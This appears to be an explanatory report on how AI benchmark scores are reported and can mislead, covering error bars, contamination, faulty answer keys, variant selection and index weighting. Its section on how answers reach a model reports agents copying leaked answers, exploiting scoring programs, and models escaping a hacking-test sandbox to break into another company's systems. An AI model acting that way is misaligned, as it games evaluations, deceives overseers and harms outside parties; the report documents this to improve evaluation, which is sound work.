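The label on Anthropic's error bars is also ambiguous. A bootstrap within problems normally means resampling a model's repeated attempts at each problem while keeping the list of problems fixed. The resulting bar covers random variation in the answers but not in the choice of problems, so it describes benchmark accuracy and is too narrow for generalized accuracy. In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, with five attempts at each problem, the bar would be about half as wide as one that covered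 both sources of variation. As Arawjo points out, it is also unclear from the label whether the bar shows one standard error or a 95% interval. If it shows one standard error, then in the same example it would be about a quarter as wide as a 95% interval that covered both sources.

Press accounts can omit what detail there is. Franzen counted 13 of 15 score lines in Anthropic's November comparison on which one of the company's two new models led. Such a count gives a half-point lead the same weight as a 20-point lead.

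### Whole numbers and tied ranks

Artificial Analysis shows its headline index as a whole number. Its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first of 74, with a score of 65. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the firm placed GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59). Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 59 and 58 in late October. Whatever the cause, both scores rose by one point in three weeks, which is as large as the gap between the two models.

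By a rough calculation, a one-point gap on the index means little. The physics test CritPt v2 makes up 10% of the index and has 40 problems, each attempted five times. If difficulty is evenly spread, the standard error of a model's physics score is about 5.4 points, or 0.54 points on the index. If two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap between them is also 0.54. A one-point lead is less than two standard errors, even before counting noise from the other eight tests. If all nine tests contributed this much noise, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.6 points. Fable's five-point lead over Carbon would still be about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck.

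The same firm is more forthcoming about AA-3D, a ranking in which people compare interactive 3D scenes without knowing which model built them. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reported the 95% intervals: 1,246 to 1,297 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 1,176 to 1,232 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A week later, Artificial Analysis announced that GPT-6.2 Astra led with 1,318, followed by Fable with 1,271 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 1,259, but gave no intervals in the text. If the newer models' intervals are about as wide as Fable's, Astra's lead is 2.6 standard errors and probably real. The 12 points between Fable and Sol are well under one standard error, so their order could easily be reversed.

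Arena deals with this problem by treating some models as tied. Its scores work like chess ratings, so the seven-point gap between its top two text models in late November means that the first would win about 51 of every 100 votes between them. Their 95% intervals also overlap. When the site was called Chatbot Arena, it ranked each model at one plus the number of models whose entire 95% interval lay above its own. Under that rule, these two would tie for first. A journalist who wants a single winner can still sort by score and ignore the tie.

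### How CAISI reported on GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 reports far more about noise than a typical launch post, but similar marks mean different things in different places. Error bars are 95% confidence intervals on the charts of capability over time and standard errors on the charts of individual benchmarks. A chart of attacks on AI agents shows the middle half of the results from five runs. The ± figures in the large results table are unlabeled.

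The shaded bands on the trend charts are also 95% intervals, but they show where the straight line through the leading models could plausibly lie, not where individual models should fall. So a new model outside the band would not by itself show that the trend had changed.

The unlabelled ± figures match the formula for a standard error, though they don't all treat repeated attempts in the same way. On GPQA Diamond, they fit one attempt at each of 198 questions. PUMaC 2024, a mathematics test, has only 55 problems, yet all five models' scores and ± figures fit 220 results, or four attempts at each problem. GLM-5.2's 95.5 ± 1.4, for example, is what 210 right answers out of 220 would give:

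√(0.955 × 0.045/220) = 0.014

This calculation counts repeated attempts at the same problem as independent results, the mistake that Zhou and colleagues describe. If GLM-5.2 always solved a given problem or always failed it, the standard error for new problems would be 2.8 points. The right figure is between 1.4 and 2.8, depending on how consistent the model was. A reader who applied the "two standard errors either side" rule to the whole table would get a reasonable interval for the science questions and one that is probably too narrow for the mathematics.

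In its executive summary, CAISI expressed its uncertainty in words, judging that GLM-5.2 was "probably" ahead of every other open-weight model at its release. The table, where the only other open-weight model is DeepSeek V4 Pro, shows why CAISI hedged. On the seven tests where both models have a ± figure, GLM-5.2 leads on five, by at most 2.1 points, and trails on two. Without pairing, none of these gaps reaches 1.3 standard errors. GLM-5.2 also leads by 39.3 to 32 on CTF Archive Diamond, a set of hacking challenges, but CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of them and gave no ± for it.

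Several small leads in the same direction are better evidence than any one of them, so "probably" is a reasonable word. But CAISI doesn't define it, and an official could take it to mean a 55% chance or a 95% chance. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to respond to a new Chinese model.

### Standard errors or 95% intervals

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score, so an error bar that extends only one is about half as long for the same data. The shorter bar contains the true value about 68% of the time if the sampling error roughly follows a bell curve.

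CAISI's chart of hacking tests shows how standard-error bars, which are shorter than 95% intervals, can make a lead look clearer than it is. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning software flaws into working attacks, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 ± 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 ± 1.1. The standard-error bars (39.6 to 41.8 and 37.0 to 39.2) don't overlap, so GPT-5.5 appears clearly ahead. The 95% intervals (38.5 to 42.9 and 35.9 to 40.3) do overlap. If the scores are independent, the gap is 1.7 times its standard error, which is not significant at the 5% level.

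Longer bars can mislead in the opposite direction. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 ± 1.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0 ± 1.8. The gap is 2.6 standard errors even without pairing, and two equally good models would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. Yet a reader might call it a draw because the 95% intervals overlap slightly, at around 84%.

Checking whether error bars overlap is an unreliable way to tell whether two scores differ, because the test uses the standard error of the gap, which neither bar shows. If two independent scores have equal standard errors and their 95% bars just touch, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 0.6% of the time, as Arawjo notes. If their standard-error bars just touch, the figure is about 16%, so only the first gap is significant at the usual 5% threshold.

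Pairing changes this because the standard error of the gap is then often about the same as that of a single score. If the standard-error bars just touch, the gap is about two standard errors, which is almost exactly the 5% threshold. So for a typical comparison on a shared test, the shorter bars are the better guide to which model is ahead. But this depends on how strongly the two models' scores happen to be correlated, and few readers could be expected to know that.

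The case for reporting standard errors is that an analyst can turn one into an interval at any confidence level, or combine two to test a difference. Reporting them also avoids claiming a level of coverage that the data may not support. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) reprints a conference checklist that allows bars of one standard error if authors state that this is what the bars show. The checklist advises authors to show two standard errors rather than claim a 96% confidence interval when they haven't verified that the errors follow a bell curve.

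Arawjo argues that people take an error bar for the full range of plausible values, so a bar with 68% coverage makes them overconfident. That is one reason to report 95% intervals instead. An interval can also be asymmetric where the data require it, whereas a standard error gives the same margin on both sides. CAISI's table used standard errors, so it gave a perfect score a margin of zero.

Arawjo's argument is stronger for charts that officials will see, because officials will read the error bar directly and are unlikely to calculate anything from it. Either convention works in a technical table if the publisher names it. Without a label, GPT-5.5's 78.0 ± 2.6 on PortBench could mean a 95% interval of 75.4 to 80.6, or 72.9 to 83.1 if 2.6 is the standard error.

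## How can readers be told that a test may have leaked or contains errors?

Even a correctly labeled 95% interval doesn't account for questions that leaked to the model or wrong answer keys, either of which can move a score much further than sampling noise. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software problems, has both faults. OpenAI released it in August 2024, then stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the official fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks, and that many of the grading tests rejected correct work. CAISI still used the benchmark when it assessed GLM-5.2.

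### How answers reach a model

The simplest way for a test to leak is through a public copy. Researchers usually post their tests on the web so that others can run them, and developers train models on huge collections of web text. Even careful developers can therefore train on test questions by accident. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose makers publish that data. They found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since fixed the error.

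A reworded copy of a test question can help a model as much as an exact copy. Spiesberger and colleagues searched training data for *semantic duplicates*, items that pose the same task as a test question in different words, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the test problems from the competition website CodeForces. Some MBPP problems are standard exercises, such as flattening a nested list, and a developer probably could not train a programming model without them.

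A test can also leak even if its questions stay private. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genetics test written from published case reports. A model trained on those reports can recall the answers. A forecasting question fails in a similar way if the event took place before the model's training ended. A model tuned to a benchmark's style can likewise solve new problems without the reasoning the test was meant to measure.

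Models with web access can find answers during the test itself. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, ran three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test, with answers, from the data-sharing site Hugging Face. In one log, an agent replaced its own answer with the one it had found. Blocking the site lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on the affected questions, or half a point on the whole test. Search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved such pages, so this leak favored Perplexity's agents.

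CAISI has found leaks in its own tests. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report that agents working on SWE-bench Verified looked up newer versions of the software, which already contained the fix. This explained the agents' success in at least 0.1% of the logs. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, agents succeeded by finding answers online in at least 0.3% of the logs. Hamin and Edelman separately count cases in which an agent exploits the scoring program without learning any answer, for example by crashing a server instead of breaking into it. This explained success in at least 4.8% of the logs from one internal test.

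Cutting off internet access prevents most leaks during a test. But in July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability escaped from their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, accounts differ on whether the models got an answer key from the break-in.

### What each detection method misses

The most direct check for a leak is to search the training data for text that also appears in the test. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for matching strings of 50 characters. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied that rule to the semantic duplicates they had found, it caught 6.5% of those for CodeForces and 0.3% for MBPP. None of the other methods they tried did better, and all of them together caught 10.9% and 0.6%. Outsiders can't run this check on closed models because, as *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes, the developers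 don't disclose the training data.

Researchers can get around that problem by writing new questions in the style of an old test and checking whether scores drop. The best-known example is GSM1k, a 2024 set of school mathematics problems that imitates the test GSM8K. Han and colleagues cite it as evidence of contamination in a wide range of model families.

A lower score on new questions suggests that a model memorized the old answers, but a similar score doesn't show that the old one is reliable. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, so comparing them would not have revealed the leak. Accuracy on a separate test of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned MuSR's format and not a general skill. This is weak evidence, though, because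 Olmo 3 scores near chance on those puzzles. In another experiment, scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points when copies made up only four in 10,000 training items, the researchers' estimate of the natural rate.

One way to check for a leak is to compare a model's scores on questions that appeared before and after its training ended. Researchers have done this with new competition problems, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). A sharp fall in scores from older to newer problems suggests a leak, but the newer problems may be harder. Outsiders also have to take the developer's word for when training ended.

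Another approach is to test whether a model can reproduce a benchmark's tasks or answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each SWE-bench Verified task over 15 turns, varying its approach along the way, while another model judged how much each answer revealed. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem from a fragment of the problem's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem and its fix when given little more than the task's ID. This is strong evidence of a leak, but OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks on which it happened, so readers can't work out how much the leak raised the scores. A model that reproduces nothing may still have learned from the answers, and *Beyond the Black Box* warns that later training can erase some of the usual statistical traces of memorization.

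Statistical tests look for signs of a leak, such as a model predicting a benchmark's text better than similar text it has never seen. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three of these methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. In a controlled trial with 32 cases, half of them real leaks, the best method got 28 right, while another flagged all 32 as leaks. The best method needs a comparison set that the model has certainly not seen and that closely matches the suspect questions. It raised false alarms when the two sets differed in style.

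Even a correct verdict that a test is clean can soon become outdated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that the test may be in the next collection of web text.

### Wrong answer keys

A test that hasn't leaked can still mark correct answers wrong. OpenAI asked experienced engineers to review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That percentage applies only to the audited tasks. The flawed tasks, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the rest.

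In one of the flawed tasks, the grading tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions. A model that has memorized the original fix passes, even though a programmer who fixes the problem but picks another name fails. Faulty tests can therefore increase the advantage a model gets from a leak. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

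The same arithmetic casts doubt on some high scores. A model that solved every task except the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% in CAISI's table, so if CAISI used the original grading tests, Opus passed at least 17 or so of the flawed tasks. This doesn't prove that it had memorized the fixes, because it may have guessed some of the required details from the surrounding code. But the points above 83.6% are poor evidence of programming skill.

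OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation within five months, on 8 July according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Human reviewers counted 249 broken tasks out of 731, and AI agents working under supervision counted 200. Some faults can raise scores instead of lowering them. The reviewers judged that the grading tests in 9.4% of tasks check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because of leaked solutions, which some models copied from the projects' records of past changes, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported.

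FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, had even more errors. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 deleted in June 2026, out of an original 350. That is 42%, compared with the original estimate of 7% reported in Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. If every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a solver who answered every problem correctly would have scored 58%.

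Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all models scored higher on the corrected version and that their ranking was similar. Corrections will sometimes change the ranking, however. A wrong answer key doesn't affect the score of a model that can't solve the problem, so it lowers the strongest models' scores the most and makes the models look closer in ability than they are.

### Why neither fault fits in an error bar

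Leaks mostly push scores up and over-strict grading pushes them down, whereas an error bar extends in both directions. Widening the bar to allow for a leak would imply that the model might be better than its score, which the leak gives no reason to believe. It would also require an estimate of the leak's effect, which varies from one model to another.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the variation by leaking answers on purpose. Each of 2,048 programming tasks had four options and no clue to the right one, so a model that hadn't seen the answer could only guess. For each of two open models, Singh trained one version on the answers to half the tasks and another on the answers to the rest, then compared the two versions on the same tasks.

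| Tasks | Answers leaked? | Mistral 7B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL (database queries) | No | 25% | 25% |
| SQL (database queries) | Yes | 28% | 36% |
| Python | No | 25% | 25% |
| Python | Yes | 32% | 29% |

Both models were guessing without the answers, but with them Gemma led by almost eight points on SQL and Mistral by almost three on Python. Neither lead reflects any skill, yet the samples were so large that both leads would have looked real with normal error bars. The models are small, and Singh chose the temperature and the strength of the extra training separately for each combination, so the gains of 3.2 to 10.7 points don't carry over to frontier models. But they show that subtracting a standard number of points from every contaminated score would lower some models' scores too much and others' too little.

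### Labels, side-by-side scores and bounds

A publisher could print a risk label, such as "low", "medium" or "high", next to each score. Labels are easy to read, but a reader can't tell how many points "medium" represents, and two assessors may not choose the same label. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders classify what 29 documents disclosed about leaks and test conditions. The coders' agreement on individual questions ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The lowest values are partly an artifact, because most documents disclosed nothing on those points, which made chance agreement high.

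Angulo and colleagues propose a form in which the tester enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable" for each route by which answers can reach a model. The form has no overall grade. An "unknown" should come with a reason, since a question that nobody outside the developer could answer is different from one that the tester never looked into. Developers could still fill in the form dishonestly, but a blank would be easy to notice. Such omissions are now common. Of 38 documents in the audit, only 5% fully described their controls against direct leaks, and none covered every route. *Evaluation Cards* also has no structured field for contamination and leaves it to free text.

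Printing public and held-out scores side by side shows readers the size of the gap instead of just a category. The FACTS Grounding leaderboard publishes half of its test, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains that comparing scores on the two halves can identify models that trained on the public half. This works only if the halves are equally hard. When the scores come from different tests, a gap has several possible causes, as with DeepSeek V4's weaker results on benchmarks that its developer had not reported.

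FrontierMath shows how difficult it can be to compare scores on shared and held-out problems, even within a single test. OpenAI has access to 28 of the hardest problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI holds back another 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 shared problems and ten of the 20 held-out ones, which Epoch AI took as "no evidence of over-fitting". That is accurate, but if the two sets were equally hard, a split this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems were probably easier or had fewer errors in their answer keys, which had not yet been audited. Either difference could hide a modest benefit from OpenAI's access to the shared problems.

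A bounded adjustment is possible when the tester knows how many questions leaked. Suppose that a share f of the questions leaked and the model scored s. The score is most inflated if the model got every leaked question right, so its success rate on the other questions is at least

(s − f)/(1 − f)

This calculation gives 70% for model A in the invented law test, which scored 79% with a leak of 30%. It gives 37.9% for an agent that scored 40% on Humanity's Last Exam and retrieved answers to 3.4% of the questions, so the leak explains at most about two points. A publisher could print the range from the adjusted score to the reported one. That range would cover only the leaks that the tester found, and Han and colleagues searched for copies on a single website.

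The formula is of little use for leaks into training data, because f is usually unknown and may be close to 1. If reworded copies count, all of MBPP has leaked, leaving no clean questions to estimate from. Testers should then describe the leak in words and give a held-out score beside the description if one exists. Wrong answer keys are easier to deal with, because the tester can correct them and publish the new score with the old one. A note under a chart of SWE-bench Verified results might read: "The fixes were public before these models' training ended. At least 82 of the 500 tasks have faulty tests. The error bars do not account for either problem."

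### Secret tests and who can check them

In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary program of held-out tests. Outside organizations supply original data that nobody else can access, and developers submit models for testing. NIST isolates the data to prevent direct leaks and scores every model in the same way. Using unpublished data also guards against the weakness of the genetics test, whose secret questions were based on public sources.

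NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) program is too small to settle which frontier model is best. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes a launch with three tests and results from one model, and aims eventually for hundreds of tests and a public leaderboard that includes measures of uncertainty. The first tasks involve analyzing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. A good result would not be a safety clearance, because NIST describes the program as testing performance, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* called it "focused on AI model safety analysis".

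Using a secret test can also expose it. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that when testers reach a model through its developer's servers, the developer receives the questions in plain text. Secrecy may not reduce gaming on every test. In a simulation of 13 benchmarks, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) found that making them all private had uneven effects and increased gaming on three, but it didn't establish whether any real benchmark behaves like those three.

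The main objection to held-out tests is that outsiders can't check them. All but 12 of FrontierMath's problems are private, so the public had little chance of discovering that the error rate was six times the original estimate. By contrast, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an outsider's audit of that benchmark's public tasks, which found 15% to 24% of cases unsolvable. Readers must also trust whoever runs a private test, and ICLR Blogposts' *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that private testers can have financial incentives and conflicts of interest. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development.

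A third party could hold a test's questions, answer key and model responses in escrow, then release them when the test is retired so that others can check them. But the release could come long after policymakers have acted on the score. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues for a related idea, a sealed exam.

A test's makers can instead publish the method for generating test cases but keep the cases themselves secret. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) provides a program that creates new electrical-engineering cases by changing the numbers in public ones. Anyone can inspect the program, but only the operator knows the random seed that determines which cases are used. However, developers could use the same program to generate unlimited practice material, and Spiesberger and colleagues' results suggest that this would raise scores. The method also suits calculations better than, say, legal questions.

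*Double Blind Evals* proposes running the model and the questions inside an encrypted enclave on secure hardware, so that the developer never sees the test and the tester never sees the model's parameters. This would keep a held-out test secret through repeated use, but it wouldn't reveal errors in the answer key.

Someone outside has to read the questions to check for errors. An auditor bound by confidentiality could check a random sample and publish the error rate. A sample of 50 original FrontierMath problems would have contained about 21 faulty ones, whereas Epoch AI's first estimate of 7% implied three or four. The auditor would have to recognize the errors, though, and that low estimate suggests that experts easily miss them. Independent evaluation is also scarce. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 developers' system cards and found that 68% were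 internal, and that developers fund some of the outside groups that help evaluate their models. An auditor should therefore disclose who paid for the work and how many questions the auditor read.

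## How much does the choice of tests and settings change the ranking?

Even a secret test with a flawless answer key covers only what its makers put into it. Someone also has to choose which tests to run, how to set up the models and which results to publish. These choices matter more as the leading models get closer in performance. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, reports that this happened in 2025.

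### Which tests developers report

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) listed every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 model releases in 2025 by 11 developers, seven of them American or European and four Chinese. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 (38.5%) with only one model.

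The most common test, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If each announcement included AIME 2025 independently of the others, two picked at random would both include it only about 22% of the time (0.468²). AIME 2025 also has just 30 problems.

During the year, tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge became less common in the announcements, and tests of agents became more common. All 12 benchmarks for strategic planning dated from 2025. Developers also changed what they said a test measures. LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

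None of this proves that developers hide bad results. A test no longer separates the leading models once they all score near the top, and a new ability needs a new test. But cherry-picking would produce the same pattern, and an outsider can't distinguish the two without the scores that developers left out. Some of those scores may be in longer technical documents, which Baack and colleagues did not count.

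### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer can also keep the test fixed and choose among models. Before a launch, it usually has several versions of the new model, trained slightly differently. If it tests them all and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be too high, because chance probably raised the top version's result. OpenAI's maximum over several effort settings has the same upward bias.

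Suppose that ten variants are equally good and that each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. The chance that one score is less than x standard errors too high is Φ(x), the area under the bell curve to the left of x. The chance that all ten are is Φ(x)¹⁰, which reaches one half at x = 1.50. So half the time, the best of the ten is at least 1.5 standard errors too high. The average is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard errors, because the best score is occasionally very lucky:

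expected inflation = 1.54 × 1.5 = 2.3 points

| Equally good variants tested | Expected inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 27 | 3.0 points |
| 50 | 3.4 points |

An ordinary error bar doesn't account for selecting the highest score among several variants. With ten variants, the 95% interval around the highest score contains the true value only about 78% of the time (0.975¹⁰).

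The calculation assumes that luck affects each variant's score independently. That is reasonable if the 1.5 points come from randomness in the answers, but variants of one model also tend to get the same questions right, so an easy batch of questions raises all their scores. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, model this with a correlation ρ between the variants' scores, which multiplies the inflation by √(1 − ρ). At their three illustrative values of ρ (0.42, 0.56 and 0.71), the inflation falls from 2.3 points to 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2. Outsiders don't know the real correlation between a company's unreleased variants, or how many variants there are.

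### The dispute over Arena

The best-documented case comes from Arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 unreleased models on the site shortly before it launched Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The developers could see the scores privately and didn't have to publish them. The paper discloses that many of its authors work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

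To measure the benefit, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, since the gap is only 1.1 standard errors of the difference. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer can benefit from noise by submitting twice and keeping the better result. With intervals this wide, doing so with two identical copies raises the score by about six points on average.

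The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures from its simulation: a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena said that the spread of the simulated scores was arbitrary and estimated the true gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena's figure is plausible if the variants are equally good. Three thousand votes against evenly matched opponents give a standard error of about six points, and the best of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. Ties make the scores less noisy, which would lower this estimate.

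Gains can be larger if the variants really differ, but then part of the gain is real, because the developer has found the version voters like best. Arena considers this kind of testing a useful service. The practice becomes misleading when the version on the leaderboard isn't the one people can use. After the Llama 4 launch, Arena said in a statement quoted by Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was "customized" to appeal to human voters.

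Arena has since changed its rules. It first proposed marking a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, on 18 September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" label for any model tested anonymously before its release. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants and receive the results privately. To get a score on the leaderboard before the official release, a developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

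New votes dilute the bias gradually. If Arena pools votes from before and after the release, a model with 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones still has about 60% of its original inflation, or nearly seven of Arena's 11 points. The policy keeps the label in place until there are "enough fresh votes" but doesn't specify a number.

### What goes into an index

A composite index can mislead even without selective reporting, because its maker has to decide how much each test counts. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives equal weight to four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model designs, lists the French open-weight model Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. With equal weights, its total is 26. A ministry that needs an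 office assistant might count only knowledge work and general knowledge, which gives 36, while a laboratory that counts only coding and science gets 16.

Some of the weighting is hard to see. AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects, produces a chess-style rating instead of a percentage. To fit it into the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. Since the test has a weight of 15%, a lead of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 would be just as reasonable, and the same lead would then add 1.5 points.

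Changing the list of tests can have a larger effect than changing the weights. The Decoder reported that the top score on Artificial Analysis's index fell from 73 to 50 when the firm introduced version 4.0. The firm had removed three popular tests, including AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, and added harder ones. A legislator with one briefing from before the change and one from after could easily mistake the drop for a decline in the models' abilities.

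*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) measured how weighting and test selection affect the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six tests for 4,576 models. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 sets of random weights, and the leader changed in 38% of them. When they kept the weights close to equal, it changed in 12%. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.96), so the average in effect counted one ability twice. Removing MMLU-Pro dropped the leader to fourth place. An unusually large number of models had close scores at the top of that leaderboard, so its leader could change more easily than in a ranking of a few dozen frontier models.

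On a small table, a reader can check the effect by hand. *StoreBench* (2026) tests how well agents operate an online store. Its total score is 70% business results, 20% reliability and 10% continuity. The paper also prints the totals for weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, and for business results alone, which is enough to work out the parts. Moving 20% of the weight from business to reliability changes the total by a fifth of the difference between them. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, reliability is therefore

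0.614 + 5 × (0.748 − 0.700) = 0.854

Every model scores about 1 on continuity, so that score barely affects the ranking. The last column of this table weights business and reliability equally, which is sensible for an owner who plans to leave the agent unsupervised.

| Model | Business | Reliability | Published total | Business and reliability equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.614 | 0.854 | 0.700 | 0.73 |
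| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.833 | 0.668 | 0.70 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.820 | 0.629 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.720 | 0.552 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.803 | 0.538 | 0.60 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.646 | 0.387 | 0.44 |

The only change in the order is that GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Gemini 3.8 Flash for fifth place when reliability gets more than about half the weight of business results. The top four can't change places, because they are in the same order on both measures. Changing the weights can reorder two neighboring models only if each is better than the other on some measure.

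The same kind of check has given very different results in other recent papers. In *FinTrace* (2026), a test of financial tasks with nine metrics and 13 models, the top three stayed the same whichever metric the researchers removed. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests how well models imitate survey respondents, reducing the score to two of its components gave a ranking that correlated at only 0.50 with the original. So readers have no standard allowance to apply to an index whose publisher hasn't done the check.

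### One model, several scores

The harness can also change the order. Its most visible part is the effort setting, also called the reasoning level. A copy of the Artificial Analysis index from 31 May 2026 on the Chinese site lmlearning.cn, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, lists GPT-5.5 three times. It scored 60 at the highest level shown, 59 at the next and 57 at medium, which put it second, third and sixth. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 61, so GPT-5.5 trailed by one to four points, depending on which entry a journalist picked.

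As with Claude Fable 5.2, a higher setting doesn't always help GPT-5.5. In Mikhail Doroshenko's ranking of 1,064 entries, it was 27th at its low setting, 9th at medium and 10th at high.

Tool access and step limits can also change the ranking, though they are less visible. In the Artificial Analysis tests, an agent gets up to 500 steps for an AA-Briefcase task but only 50 for an office-automation task, and it has no internet access during AA-Briefcase. A model that works slowly but carefully will do worse under a tight limit. In a test on long PDF documents, models that accept images get images of the pages as well as the extracted text, while other models get only the text. Under the office-automation test's scoring rule, a model that completes every objective but breaks one safety rule gets zero for the task. If the test subtracted a few points instead, a model that takes more risks could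 overtake a cautious one.

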